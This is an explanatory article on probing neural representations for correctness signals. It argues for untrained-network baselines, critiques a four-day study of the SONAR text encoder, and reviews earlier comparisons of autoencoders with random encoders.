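# Random-initialisation baselines for probing correctness signals in neural representations

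## Probes, reconstruction training and untrained networks

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict some property of a neural network's input from the numbers inside the network. The idea came from neuroscience, where researchers had trained classifiers on recordings of brain activity, as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) recount in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*. It took hold in machine learning in the mid-2010s as a way to find out what a network's internal numbers represent, such as the tense of a sentence's main verb or the objects in a picture.

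Some probes can distinguish valid from invalid text in networks that were never trained to judge validity. But probes also score well on untrained networks with random weights, so a high score doesn't show how much of the signal comes from training.

### What a probe measures

A neural network processes a sentence in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, and usually passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The output is a list of numbers, often several hundred or several thousand long, called an internal vector, representation or embedding. Researchers probe frozen networks, meaning networks whose weights are no longer being changed. They feed in sentences, record the vectors and train the probe on them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes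 to thermometers because they take a reading without influencing the network.

The usual linear probe for a yes-or-no question is logistic regression. Write *h* for the internal vector and *y* for the label, 1 for valid and 0 for invalid. The probe's estimate that the input is valid is

$$p(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where *w* is a list of as many numbers as *h* has, and *b* is a single number. Suppose the vector had only two numbers, *h* = (2, −1), and training had arrived at *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1. Then *w·h* + *b* = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe classes the sentence as valid. Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy over *N* labelled examples,

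$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of vectors, and the probe cuts that space in two with a flat boundary. If valid and invalid vectors interleave in some curved pattern, a linear probe will miss it where a larger probe might not.

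Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used to train the probe. Accuracy on the training examples is almost worthless as evidence, because a linear probe can fit almost any labels if the vectors are large enough. With 1,000 numbers per vector, it can nearly always separate 1,000 training examples perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) used 100,000 sentences per probing task for training, 10,000 for choosing the probe's settings (validation) and 10,000 for the final test. They balanced the classes, so guessing scores 50% on a two-way task. For verb tense, they also kept the test set's target verb forms out of the training set, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising particular verbs.

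One of their tasks is effectively a correctness task, though they don't call it that. They took sentences from books, swapped two adjacent words in half of them ("What you are doing out there?") and had a classifier identify which ones were intact. A correctness signal is above-chance classifier accuracy at telling valid inputs from invalid ones. "Valid" may mean grammatical, true, runnable or legal, depending on the material; *Investigating Internal Representations of Correctness*, a study of the SONAR text encoder, covered grammar, arithmetic, Python code and chess. The term does not imply that the network has a concept of correctness.

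The probe's labels complicate the claim that a signal emerged without supervision. The network may have learned without supervision, since nobody marked its training sentences as valid or invalid, but the probe was trained on sentences that were marked. A space of 1,000 dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and training on these labels picks out one that lines up with validity. Different labels might have picked out a direction for sentence length or verb tense from the same vectors. Every probing result is therefore partly supervised. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the probe's score as a function of the probe, the network, the data that trained the network, and the data that trained and tested the probe, so an accuracy of 72% depends on all four.

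### Reconstruction training and three other objectives

Reconstruction training teaches a network to reproduce its input from an internal vector, with no labels for correctness. Take the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". An encoder turns it into a single vector *z*. A decoder, which receives *z* and the earlier words but has no other access to the sentence, assigns a probability to each possible next word. The loss adds up how badly it did on the words of the original:

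$$L=-\sum_{t}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},z)$$

If the decoder gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 as the second word, that word adds about 0.1 to the loss, compared with 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the weights of both halves to reduce the total loss over a large body of text.

In practice the reconstruction is approximate. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, give an example in which the decoder reproduced a long sentence about a Canadian professor almost exactly, including the names, but changed "chair" to "chairman" and "cautioned" to "warned". They also warn that some of what a decoder gets right may come from its own knowledge of the language and not from the vector. A good reconstruction is therefore imperfect evidence of what the vector holds.

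Nothing in the loss mentions grammar or truth, and a false sum is as good a target as a true one. If the vectors nevertheless carry a readable mark of validity, it got there as a by-product, which is what makes the claim interesting. Much of the evidence on correctness signals, though, comes from networks with other training objectives:

| Objective | Input | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoding | The cat sat on the mat | The cat sat on the mat |
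| Denoising autoencoding | The sat cat on mat | The cat sat on the mat |
| Masked-word prediction | The cat ____ on the mat | sat |
| Next-word prediction | The cat sat on the | mat |

These objectives differ in how strongly they push a network to learn what valid text looks like. A plain autoencoder can succeed by copying its input. Duquenne and colleagues say that this objective encourages fine-grained detail and is unlikely, by itself, to produce a representation of meaning. Denoising trains a network to reconstruct a valid sentence from a damaged one, so it would be surprising if the network learned nothing about the regularities of valid sentences. Masked-word and next-word prediction both train a network to predict which words fit where, which involves a good deal of grammar and some facts.

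Next-word prediction is also the furthest from copying. In the form that Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) give in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the model computes

$$P(y\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{emb}(x)^{\top}\,\mathrm{unemb}(y)\big)$$

A next-word model compares its final vector for a text such as "He is the" with a vector for each candidate next word, such as "king", and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The final vector has to give likely next words high scores, but it need not preserve the whole input. A correctness signal in a next-word model is therefore rather weak evidence that an autoencoder would have one.

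These distinctions are even less clear in real systems. SONAR's training loss combines translation with a term of weight 0.1 that pulls the vectors of translated sentences together and a denoising term of weight 0.01. The label "text autoencoder" therefore describes SONAR's abilities reasonably well but its training only loosely.

### Untrained networks

Training usually starts from random initialisation, which means drawing each weight from a chosen distribution, commonly one centred on zero whose spread shrinks as the layers get wider. An untrained network is one that still has these initial weights.

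An untrained network's output is useless as text, but its internal vectors still carry information about the input. The weights are fixed after random initialisation, so the same sentence gives the same vector every time. Different sentences almost always give different vectors, provided the architecture registers word order. A probe can use these differences, and the studies that Belinkov reviews found that probes could decode a significant amount from random features.

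The untrained baseline is the score that the same probe gets on the same task when the network has the same architecture but random weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a paper on networks that generate molecules, describes the baseline's purpose as separating what training contributes from what the architecture and input features "provide for free". The label "untrained" needs checking because such a baseline can still include trained components. The untrained encoders that Conneau and colleagues used have random weights but take pre-trained word vectors as input, so part of what a probe finds in them may come from the training of those vectors.

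### Three scores and three claims

In a hypothetical balanced test of valid against invalid sentences, guessing scores 50%, a probe on the untrained network scores 70%, and a probe on the trained network scores 72%. A researcher might cite the 72% as evidence for any of three claims: that the vectors contain information about validity, that training made this information easier to read, or that the network uses it.

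The 22 points between 50 and 72 support presence. They do not support much more, since the untrained network clears the same bar with 70. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show just how little presence amounts to. An encoder computes its vector *R* from the sentence *S* and nothing else, so by the data-processing inequality *R* cannot hold more information about a property *Y* than the sentence does:

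$$I(Y;R)\le I(Y;S)$$

If no two sentences share a vector, then *R* also determines *S*, so the inequality holds in the other direction too and the two quantities are equal. Their proof covers the word-by-word vectors of BERT, a model trained to predict masked words, but the argument also applies to a single sentence vector under the same condition. An encoder that meets this condition holds exactly as much information about validity as the text itself, whether its weights are trained or random.

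Pimentel and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that probing is well grounded. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, concluded instead that the amount of information was the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document holds the same information about its topic as the plain text, but the topic is far easier to learn from the plain text. The second interpretation seems better. A linear probe can usefully measure how much of the decoding the network has already done.

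Subtracting the untrained baseline of 70 from the trained network's probe score of 72 leaves the 2 points that are relevant to training. The other 20 of the trained network's 22 points above chance were available before training began. Subtraction is the simplest way to account for the baseline, and Hewitt and colleagues interpret such a difference as an estimate of how much more accessible the property is in one representation than in the other.

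Even the remaining 2 points may be due to chance. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2 points with 1,000 test sentences and about 0.6 with 10,000. The untrained network's score of 70 would also change with another draw of random weights. The difference can even be negative if training makes validity harder to decode than it was at initialisation.

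Subtraction can also hide a real difference. Out of 100 sentences, the two probes might agree on 70 correct answers, with the trained network's probe adding 2 more. Or the trained network's probe might get 30 right that the other misses, while missing 28 that the other gets. Both cases leave a remainder of 2. To separate them, Hewitt and colleagues propose giving one probe both vectors at once. With *B* for the baseline's vector and φ(*X*) for the trained network's, they compute

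$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

where Perf is the probe's score and the **0** is a placeholder of zeros. Their own baseline was a set of word vectors, but the same formula accepts an untrained network. The trained network then earns credit for what it adds and loses nothing for what it lacks. The choice of measure matters as well, because a remainder that looks small in accuracy may look larger in other units.

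A small gap between the trained and untrained scores also doesn't show that training achieved little. The molecule generator in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* produces useful molecules only after training, and the paper concludes that probes of this kind are insensitive to what training accomplished. Similarly, a score of 72 for the trained network against 70 for the untrained one means that this probe is not strong evidence that training produced the signal. The network may still have learned a great deal, perhaps including something about validity that no linear boundary can pick out.

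None of the gaps supports the claim that the network uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, use the presence of a particular letter in a sentence as an example of a task-irrelevant property. A probe might well detect the letter from a sentence vector, but this would not show that the network relied on it. Ivanova and colleagues explain that neuroscientists call a version of this problem "decoding from the retina". A classifier may be able to use retinal activity to identify the object a person is looking at, even though the retina does not recognise objects.

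Probing does not involve the network's own task once the researcher has collected the vectors, so showing that the network uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. For example, a researcher could remove the direction *w* from the vector and check whether the decoder's reconstructions change as expected if information about validity were lost. The intervention would be just as necessary if the three scores had been 50, 50 and 99.

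## The study that found correctness in a text encoder

The SONAR correctness study was a final-week project at ARENA 5.0, an AI safety training programme, and took about four days. It investigated whether a text autoencoder learns a notion of correctness because this helps with reconstruction. The idea was that a compressed text is easier to rebuild if you know it follows certain rules. Samuel Nellessen listed the study in his personal newsletter in August 2025, and it also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post.

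SONAR, which Meta released in 2023, turns a text into a single vector of 1,024 numbers. Its encoder computes one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages them. Nellessen collected these vectors for valid and invalid texts and examined them with principal component analysis (PCA), which uses no labels and finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and with a logistic regression probe.

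### The results

| Material | Valid examples | Invalid examples | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Grammatical sentences | The same sentences, jumbled | 94% | 93% |
| Addition | "The result of X + Y is Z", with the right Z | The same, with a random Z | 80% | 76% |
| Subtraction, multiplication | Correct equations | Incorrect equations | Not given | Below chance |
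| Python | Working functions | Functions with syntax errors or a division by zero | 98% | 96% |
| Chess | Random legal games | Games with illegal moves added | Not given | Weak |

The word-order result is the best supported. Nellessen first compared grammatical sentences with random text, and PCA separated the two clearly. But random text differs from grammatical sentences in much more than grammar, so Nellessen replaced it with real sentences whose words had been jumbled, which gave both classes the same vocabulary. PCA no longer separated them, but the probe still reached 93%.

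Nellessen intended chess as a harder test. The games were random, so SONAR was unlikely to have memorised them, and the illegal moves were still written in proper chess notation. The probe did better on games with more illegal moves. Nellessen also trained probes to predict facts about the board, such as whether White still had a queen and which side had more pieces. None of them beat the majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common answer. Nellessen concluded that SONAR has no semantic understanding of chess, but allowed that it might encode the board in a way that linear probes miss.

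In the study's ranking of domains, code comes first, followed by grammar, arithmetic and chess. This ranking may not be reliable, because the scores depend heavily on how wrong the incorrect examples are.

The order might have been different if the wrong sums had been off by one, or if each broken function had differed from a working one by a single digit.

### What else the probes could have read

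Each dataset may contain surface cues that can separate the classes without using the rules. The cues below are inferences from how Nellessen made the examples, not findings.

For the sums, the study doesn't give the ranges of the numbers, so suppose that X, Y and the wrong answers are all spread evenly from 0 to 100. About half of the correct sums are above 100, and none of the wrong answers are. A probe that ignored X and Y and accepted an equation only when its stated answer, Z, was above 100 would classify all the incorrect equations and half of the correct ones correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. The study's probe scored 76% on the test. The spread of its scores also fits this explanation, because the correct equations formed two clusters and the probe misclassified some of them.

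The multiplication result counts against this explanation. With the same ranges, about 94% of products exceed 100, so the same rule would score about 97%, yet the multiplication probe scored below chance. Either the wrong products came from a different range or the size of Z isn't the explanation.

Below-chance scores are odd, since a probe that finds nothing should score near 50%. A small test set could produce them by luck. A split could also produce them if it puts a correct equation in the training set and its incorrect version in the test set, because a probe that has memorised the numbers X and Y will label the incorrect version as correct.

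In the Python data, a classifier could detect division by zero by matching a slash followed by a zero, without representing anything about how Python runs. The working functions printed a string or added something to a dictionary, so they may also have used different words from the broken ones. PCA separated the two classes cleanly, as it had in the discarded comparison with random text. This suggests that the working and broken functions differed in more than validity. A stricter test would use pairs of functions with the same characters, where one contains "10 / 0" and fails and the other contains "0 / 10" and runs.

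Jumbled sentences keep their words but lose almost all their neighbouring word pairs. In an eight-word sentence, a random shuffle preserves on average fewer than one of the seven pairs, while the milder word-swap test by Conneau and colleagues breaks at most three. A probe could therefore do well by detecting unlikely neighbours such as "the of", which is only a small part of grammar. "The keys to the cabinet is missing" would be much harder to catch this way, because every neighbouring pair in it looks normal.

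Unusual notation could also explain the chess result more simply. SONAR averages its token vectors, so one strange move in a long game shifts the average only slightly, and several shift it more. A probe that detected only unusual notation would therefore become more accurate as the number of illegal moves rose. Legality depends on where the pieces stand, and the probes did not find the board position, so the weak signal probably comes from something other than legality.

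Text length is another possible cue. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on paraphrases that mislead image models, reports that a single coordinate of SONAR's vector had a correlation of −0.956 with text length across 790 texts. Randomly chosen coordinates had an average correlation strength of 0.20. The paper describes the vector as having 768 numbers, not 1,024, so its set-up may have differed. A linear probe could read length almost directly from such a coordinate. Jumbling leaves the number of words unchanged, but a larger sum can have more digits and a syntax error can add or remove a character.

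### How Meta trained SONAR

The study credits the signal to reconstruction, but reconstruction was a small part of SONAR's training. Duquenne and colleagues started from the weights of NLLB 1B, an existing translation model, and trained for another 100,000 updates on SONAR's weighted mix of translation, similarity and denoising losses. The similarity term is the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. The weights don't translate exactly into shares of influence, since the three losses differ in size. The alternatives that Duquenne and colleagues tried are more informative:

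| Training objective | Reconstruction score | Error in matching translations |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6% |
| Translation + plain autoencoding | 94.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation + 0.1 × denoising | 41.6 | 26.2% |
| Translation + 0.1 × similarity | 27.2 | 14.3% |
| SONAR's objective: translation + 0.1 × similarity + 0.01 × denoising | 32.4 | 15.2% |

The reconstruction score is BLEU, which measures how many short runs of word pieces the output shares with the original, on a scale up to 100. These figures are averages over 200 languages. Training on translation alone gives 28.6, so SONAR's full objective adds less than four points. Plain autoencoding gives a far higher score, but Duquenne and colleagues dropped it because the vectors of different languages moved further apart and the score for translation into English fell from 33.2 to 17.6. They later raised SONAR's reconstruction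 score to 41.7 by training the decoder further. This didn't change the encoder or the vectors that a probe reads.

SONAR reconstructs English much better than these averages suggest. In *Investigating representations in the embedding in SONAR text*, a companion project from the same ARENA week, the decoder seemed to return about 300 short English sentences and their Spanish translations word for word, each in its own language. But SONAR evidently gained much of this ability through translation.

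Translation also depends more directly on grammar than reconstruction does. To translate "The dog bit the man" into a language with a different word order, a model has to represent who bit whom, whereas an autoencoder can copy the words in sequence. The 93% on word order may therefore come from translation training, including NLLB's training before SONAR existed, so it is weak evidence about what reconstruction produces.

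### The decoder-efficiency hypothesis

Nellessen proposed the "Decoder Efficiency Hypothesis" to explain the Python result, then extended it to language. Under this hypothesis, valid text is easier to compress and reconstruct because it follows consistent rules, and training finds shortcuts for common valid patterns. Nellessen links this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text.

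The idea is plausible. Eight different words can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, so specifying a random order takes log₂ 40,320, or about 15 bits. Grammar and meaning rule out most of those orders in a real sentence, so specifying its order takes far fewer bits. A vector that preserves a jumbled sentence therefore has to hold more information about order than one that preserves a real sentence, and a probe might detect the difference.

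However, the study didn't compare how well SONAR reconstructs valid and invalid text, so the first step of the hypothesis is untested. The pressure to compress may also be weak. The model with plain autoencoding scored 94.6 with the same kind of single-vector bottleneck, and Duquenne and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is not a hard limit. SONAR's objective also didn't reward it for preserving jumbled text, and if anything, denoising favours vectors that leave out the damage.

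Nellessen suggests the ranking reflects how common each kind of text was in training, with code and natural language both heavily represented. This explanation is weakest for code, where the signal was strongest, because Duquenne and colleagues describe a training set of sentences paired with translations, some mined automatically, and mention no code corpus. The training set may still have included some code, but a visible division by zero seems a more likely source of the 96%.

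The companion project, *Investigating representations in the embedding in SONAR text*, has evidence on both sides. In one experiment, the decoder perfectly reproduced encoded strings of filler symbols with the word "dog" at one position, up to about 30 tokens long, so invalid text isn't always hard to reconstruct. In another, an edit to the vector should have turned "dog a bit dog b" into "dog a apple dog b", but the decoder produced "dog a likes dog b", replacing the verb with another verb instead of the noun.

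That second result suggests a preference for valid text, but the preference may lie in the decoder, and the probe uses only the vector that the encoder outputs. If the decoder supplies grammar by itself, the vector could even have less need to encode it. Settling this would require changing the training or intervening on the vectors.

### Transfer across languages

Nellessen reported that the probe trained on English sentences also worked in other languages, and took this as a sign that SONAR captures universal syntactic patterns. But SONAR is trained to give translations similar embeddings, so a good deal of transfer should happen even if it doesn't capture such patterns.

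The companion project makes it possible to see why. In *Investigating representations in the embedding in SONAR text*, the vector of an English sentence was always closer to that of its Spanish translation than to that of a random sentence. The step from English to Spanish was also nearly the same for every pair. Call this step *c*. The score of an English-trained probe on a Spanish sentence is then

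$$w\cdot h_{\text{Spanish}}+b\;\approx\;(w\cdot h_{\text{English}}+b)+w\cdot c$$

Every score moves by the same amount, *w·c*. If that amount is small, the probe classifies the Spanish sentence the same way as the English one, whatever property it was trained on. A probe for topic would transfer too, so transfer alone doesn't show that SONAR has found a universal grammar.

The argument is not conclusive, because SONAR's training aligned real sentences with their translations, not jumbled ones. SONAR could place a jumbled Spanish sentence anywhere in its embedding space, so success on the invalid half of the data would be more informative than success on the valid half.

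Alignment doesn't guarantee transfer either. Shardlow (2025), in *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings*, trained a small network to turn the SONAR vectors of complicated English sentences into those of simpler ones, then applied it to German and Spanish. Its scores on SARI, a standard measure of simplification, were 38.1 and 35.0 on two English test sets, 37.2 in German, and only 26.0 in Spanish. The Spanish texts were medical, but so was the English set that scored 35.0, so the subject matter probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

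The grammar probe's transfer could therefore be a real finding, depending on how accurate it was. Nellessen reports neither the languages nor the accuracies, and 90% would be much stronger evidence than 60%.

### The missing comparisons

Nellessen acknowledges that linear probes can find spurious patterns and that the study was limited to one week and two methods. The only baseline it reports is a majority-class baseline for the chess board. It has no untrained-encoder baseline, although Conneau and colleagues had already run untrained encoders on their word-swap task. Without one, the share of the probe's 43 points above chance on the jumbled sentences that comes from training could be anything from almost none to all.

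A text-only baseline, which is a classifier using surface features such as length or word pairs and no network, would test the cues described above. Probing the original NLLB encoder would also be useful, since a score of 93% would mean that SONAR's own training had added nothing measurable.

The study also leaves out the number of examples. With 100 test equations, the standard error on an accuracy of 76% is about 4 points, and with 1,000 it is about 1.4.

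Later work, *SONAR SAEs* (Pochinkov and Darmawan, 2025), offers a way to look for validity without labels. It released sparse autoencoders for SONAR, one-layer networks trained to reconstruct SONAR's vectors from a few active units. One has 131,072 units, about 64 of which are active for any given text. If one of those units turned on mainly for jumbled sentences, the distinction between valid and jumbled sentences would be prominent enough to find without a labelled probe. Attributing that distinction to training would still require the same check on an untrained SONAR.

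## Controlled comparisons of encoders trained to reconstruct and left untrained

The SONAR study had no untrained baseline, but one exists for some older and much smaller text encoders. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues probed three encoder designs, both with random weights and after reconstruction training. In three of their tasks, the probe had to detect whether a sentence had been altered, so their results are the most direct evidence of how much reconstruction training adds to a correctness signal. The gain ranged from nothing to about 13 points, depending on the encoder and the kind of alteration.

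### The encoders and the tasks

Two of the encoders are LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one word at a time, here in both directions, and carry a memory forward. BiLSTM-last uses the final memory as the sentence vector, while BiLSTM-max takes the largest value of each coordinate across all words. The gated convolutional encoder passes short windows of neighbouring words through eight layers and also takes the maximum at the end. The LSTMs have about 4 million parameters and the convolutional encoder about 12 million.

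For reconstruction training, the encoders learned to reproduce English sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. The test sentences came from books. Half of them were intact and half had one of three changes:

- **Swapped words:** two adjacent words change places.
- **Replaced word:** another noun or verb takes the place of the original, as in "if it was real or a spoonful", where the book had "ploy". Conneau and colleagues chose replacements that form word pairs about as common as the original ones.
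- **Swapped clauses:** the clauses on either side of a word such as "but" change places, so that "I can still feel each one" comes before "they might be only memories" instead of after it.

The main results use a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) as the probe, which is a small network that can draw curved boundaries.

### What reconstruction training added

| Accuracy (%) | Swapped words | Replaced word | Swapped clauses |
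|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-last, untrained | 49.8 | 51.1 | 64.3 |
| BiLSTM-last, autoencoder | 62.0 | 49.9 | 65.1 |
| BiLSTM-max, untrained | 70.6 | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| BiLSTM-max, autoencoder | 71.9 | 73.4 | 71.7 |
| Convolutional, untrained | 62.0 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Convolutional, autoencoder | 71.9 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Word-pair classifier, no encoder | 63.8 | 39.9 | 55.7 |
| People | 98.0 | 81.2 | 85.0 |

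The convolutional encoder gained 10 to 13 points from reconstruction training on every task. BiLSTM-last gained 12 points on swapped words and almost nothing on the other tasks. BiLSTM-max gained little on any task.

After training, though, BiLSTM-max and the convolutional encoder were within a point of each other on all three tasks, so their remainders differ because their untrained scores do. A small remainder therefore doesn't show that reconstruction leaves a property out of the vector, because the random encoder may already have made the property about as easy to read as training would.

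The word-pair classifier, a text-only baseline, scores higher on swapped words than even the trained BiLSTM-last. The best autoencoder score, 71.9, is only 8 points above the classifier's and 26 below people's. SONAR scores 93%, but on fully jumbled sentences, where a word-pair classifier would probably also score higher than it does on swapped words.

Conneau and colleagues also repeated the whole comparison with logistic regression, the kind of probe that Nellessen used on SONAR. Subtracting the untrained score from the autoencoder score gives these remainders:

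| Encoder | Probe | Swapped words | Replaced word | Swapped clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-last | MLP | +12.2 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| BiLSTM-last | Linear | +7.9 | +0.8 | −2.0 |
| BiLSTM-max | MLP | +1.3 | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| BiLSTM-max | Linear | −0.8 | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| Convolutional | MLP | +9.9 | +12.1 | +12.8 |
| Convolutional | Linear | +6.1 | +8.4 | +11.5 |

The average remainder is 5.7 points with the MLP and 3.7 with the linear probe. The linear probe apparently misses some of what reconstruction adds.

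The convolutional encoder's MLP remainders may be too large. Its untrained MLP and logistic regression scores are identical on eight of the nine tasks where they should differ, which doesn't happen with any other encoder. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the logistic regression results into the MLP table. If so, the MLP remainders compare a stronger probe on the trained network with a weaker one on the untrained network, and only the linear remainders are fair.

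SONAR was trained mostly on translation, so the translation encoders in the same study are also relevant. With BiLSTM-max and the MLP probe, training on translation from English into French, German or Finnish added 1 to 3 points on swapped words and 7 to 8 on swapped clauses. Training the encoder to output grammatical parse trees added 11.5 points on swapped words. Training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another lowered all three scores, and the score on replaced words fell from 73.3 to 62.1.

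Conneau and colleagues gave every encoder, trained or random, the same fixed, pre-trained fastText word vectors. Averaging those vectors without an encoder scores 50.8 on swapped words, near chance, because an average ignores word order. But a random encoder that registers order can combine it with the information about meaning and part of speech in the word vectors. The differences in score between trained and random encoders therefore measure what reconstruction adds to trained word vectors, which is less than the total effect of training.

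### An unexplained score on replaced words

The untrained BiLSTM-max score of 73.3 on replaced words is strange, because the replacement can occur anywhere in the sentence, so word position shouldn't help, and the average of the word vectors scores only 54.2. Conneau and colleagues suggested that some bias in the architecture was responsible but could not identify it. The errors didn't explain the score either. The probe classed "reunite" as a replacement in "I didn't come here to reunite you" (the book had "undermine"), although people found the sentence perfectly acceptable.

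Several results give reason to suspect the evaluation rather than the architecture. BiLSTM-max scores between 73.2 and 73.6 on this task whether it is untrained or trained on reconstruction, translation into any of the three languages, parse trees or next-sentence prediction. If the encoder were detecting odd words, its accuracy should vary more across such different training conditions. BiLSTM-last, which doesn't take a maximum, never scores above 55.6.

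In a set of sentences that people had judged, the probe also labelled 83% as modified, when only 52% were. Even if it caught every modified sentence, its accuracy on that set could be at most 69% (the 52% that were modified plus the 17% it labelled unmodified), which is below the 73.3%.

The score also failed to reappear when Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, ran random encoders on the same tasks. They used GloVe word vectors, much larger sentence vectors and logistic regression:

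| Accuracy (%) | Swapped words | Replaced word | Swapped clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random LSTM, with maximum | 55.2 | 49.7 | 63.1 |
| Random echo state network | 62.9 | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| InferSent (trained on inference) | 57.3 | 53.0 | 65.8 |
| SkipThought (trained on neighbouring sentences) | 69.4 | 54.5 | 68.9 |

An echo state network is a recurrent network whose random weights are scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades. Both random networks score at chance on replaced words, and the trained ones score barely above it.

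Wieting and Kiela also found a bug-like effect that might explain the difference. Encoders process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros. If the maximum includes the padding, any negative coordinate becomes zero, so a sentence's vector depends on which other sentences are in its batch. This would be harmless if batches were random, but the standard evaluation software sorts sentences by length first. In four sentiment and opinion datasets, between 70% and 92% of the affected sentences belonged to the same class, so the padding gave the probe information about the label that was unrelated to the text. This could happen if, for example, the software also sorted sentences of equal length by label.

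They did not test the replaced-word task for this, so the explanation is a guess, though it fits the pattern of high scores in the two encoders that take a maximum. If correct, it would also cast doubt on the other BiLSTM-max results, because a clue available to both the trained and untrained encoders would raise both scores and could hide a real gain from training. BiLSTM-last would then give the cleanest comparison, with reconstruction adding 8 to 12 points on swapped words and roughly nothing on the other two tasks.

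### What reconstruction makes easier or harder to read

Reconstruction training can also make a property much harder to read. In the word-content task, the probe identifies which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. Its accuracy is 88.8% on the untrained BiLSTM-max but only 17.5% after reconstruction training, a drop of 71.3 points. An autoencoder can't rebuild a sentence without its words, so they are presumably still in the vector. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the vector stores them in a complex way that their probe can't easily read. The random encoder does better because it keeps the word vectors close to their original form.

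Sentence length, by contrast, rises from 73.3% to 99.1% in the same encoder. Length helps a decoder stop at the right word, and Zinkovich and colleagues found a similar length signal in SONAR. Reconstruction training evidently reorganises the vector to suit the decoder. Whether it makes validity easier to read depends on whether the decoder benefits from having validity in the vector, and some evidence suggests that the benefit is small.

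*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) trained LSTM autoencoders on a million Wikipedia sentences. One probe received a sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicted which word came first. It was 91% accurate with 1,000-dimensional sentence vectors. The study had no untrained encoder, but it did include a version of a text-only baseline. With averaged word vectors, which discard order, the probe was 70% accurate. It did nearly as well with only the two word vectors, because English word order is regular enough for a probe to guess that "the" usually comes before "cat".

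Adi and colleagues then jumbled the sentences and gave them to the same trained encoders. The probes recovered length, word content and word order about as well as before, with a small drop for order. But the decoder's reconstruction score (BLEU) fell from 32.5 to 8.2. They concluded that most of the language-specific information is in the decoder, which researchers usually discard before probing.

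Valid text was easier for this autoencoder to reconstruct, which is a step in Nellessen's decoder-efficiency hypothesis that the SONAR study didn't test. But the advantage seems to come from what the decoder has learned about English, while the encoder handles jumbled and normal sentences in much the same way. A probe is given only the encoder's output. Adi and colleagues never trained a probe to tell normal sentences from jumbled ones, so there could still be a difference that a probe could detect, but their results give no particular reason to expect a strong one.

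Plain reconstruction may be unusual in how little it makes an encoder depend on normal word order. A SkipThought encoder's accuracy on sentence length fell from 82.1% to 68.2% when its input sentences were jumbled, and its other two scores also fell. Training to predict neighbouring sentences had made that encoder depend more on normal word order.

### How many labelled examples the probe has

The remainder can change sign with the number of labelled examples. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared LSTMs trained on several objectives, using text from the same sources, with an untrained LSTM whose word vectors were also random. The probes predicted each word's part of speech or its supertag, one of 1,327 more detailed labels for how a word combines with those around it. These labels describe grammar rather than correctness, but a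 vector that makes them easy to read should also make ungrammatical sentences easier to detect.

The table gives first-layer supertag accuracies. Training used 5 million sentences, and the autoencoder and translation model had no attention (a mechanism that would give the decoder access to individual input words).

| Network | All labelled data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
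| Autoencoder | 83.7 | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| Translation | 91.2 | 87.6 | 80.7 |
| Two-way language model | 92.4 | 88.9 | 82.4 |
| Each word's most common tag | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

With all the labelled data (about 50,000 sentences, including the test sentences), the untrained network beats the autoencoder by 1.7 points, but with 1% of the data the autoencoder leads by 7.8 points. Zhang and Bowman found that, when the probe had all its data, the untrained network was only 3 points behind their best model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. With 1%, it did worse than giving each word its most common tag.

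They suspected that the probe was memorising. If the vector for "running" in "was running the" also reveals the words on either side, a probe with enough examples can memorise which tags go with which combinations of words, even if the network hasn't represented any grammar. A few hundred sentences contain too few combinations for this to work.

Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers to take a network's vector at one word and identify a word a few places away, out of about 1,000 candidates. The classifiers did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. Training had made neighbouring words harder to recover and grammatical categories easier to recover. A probe on a trained network therefore needs fewer examples, because it can treat "running" and "chairing" alike.

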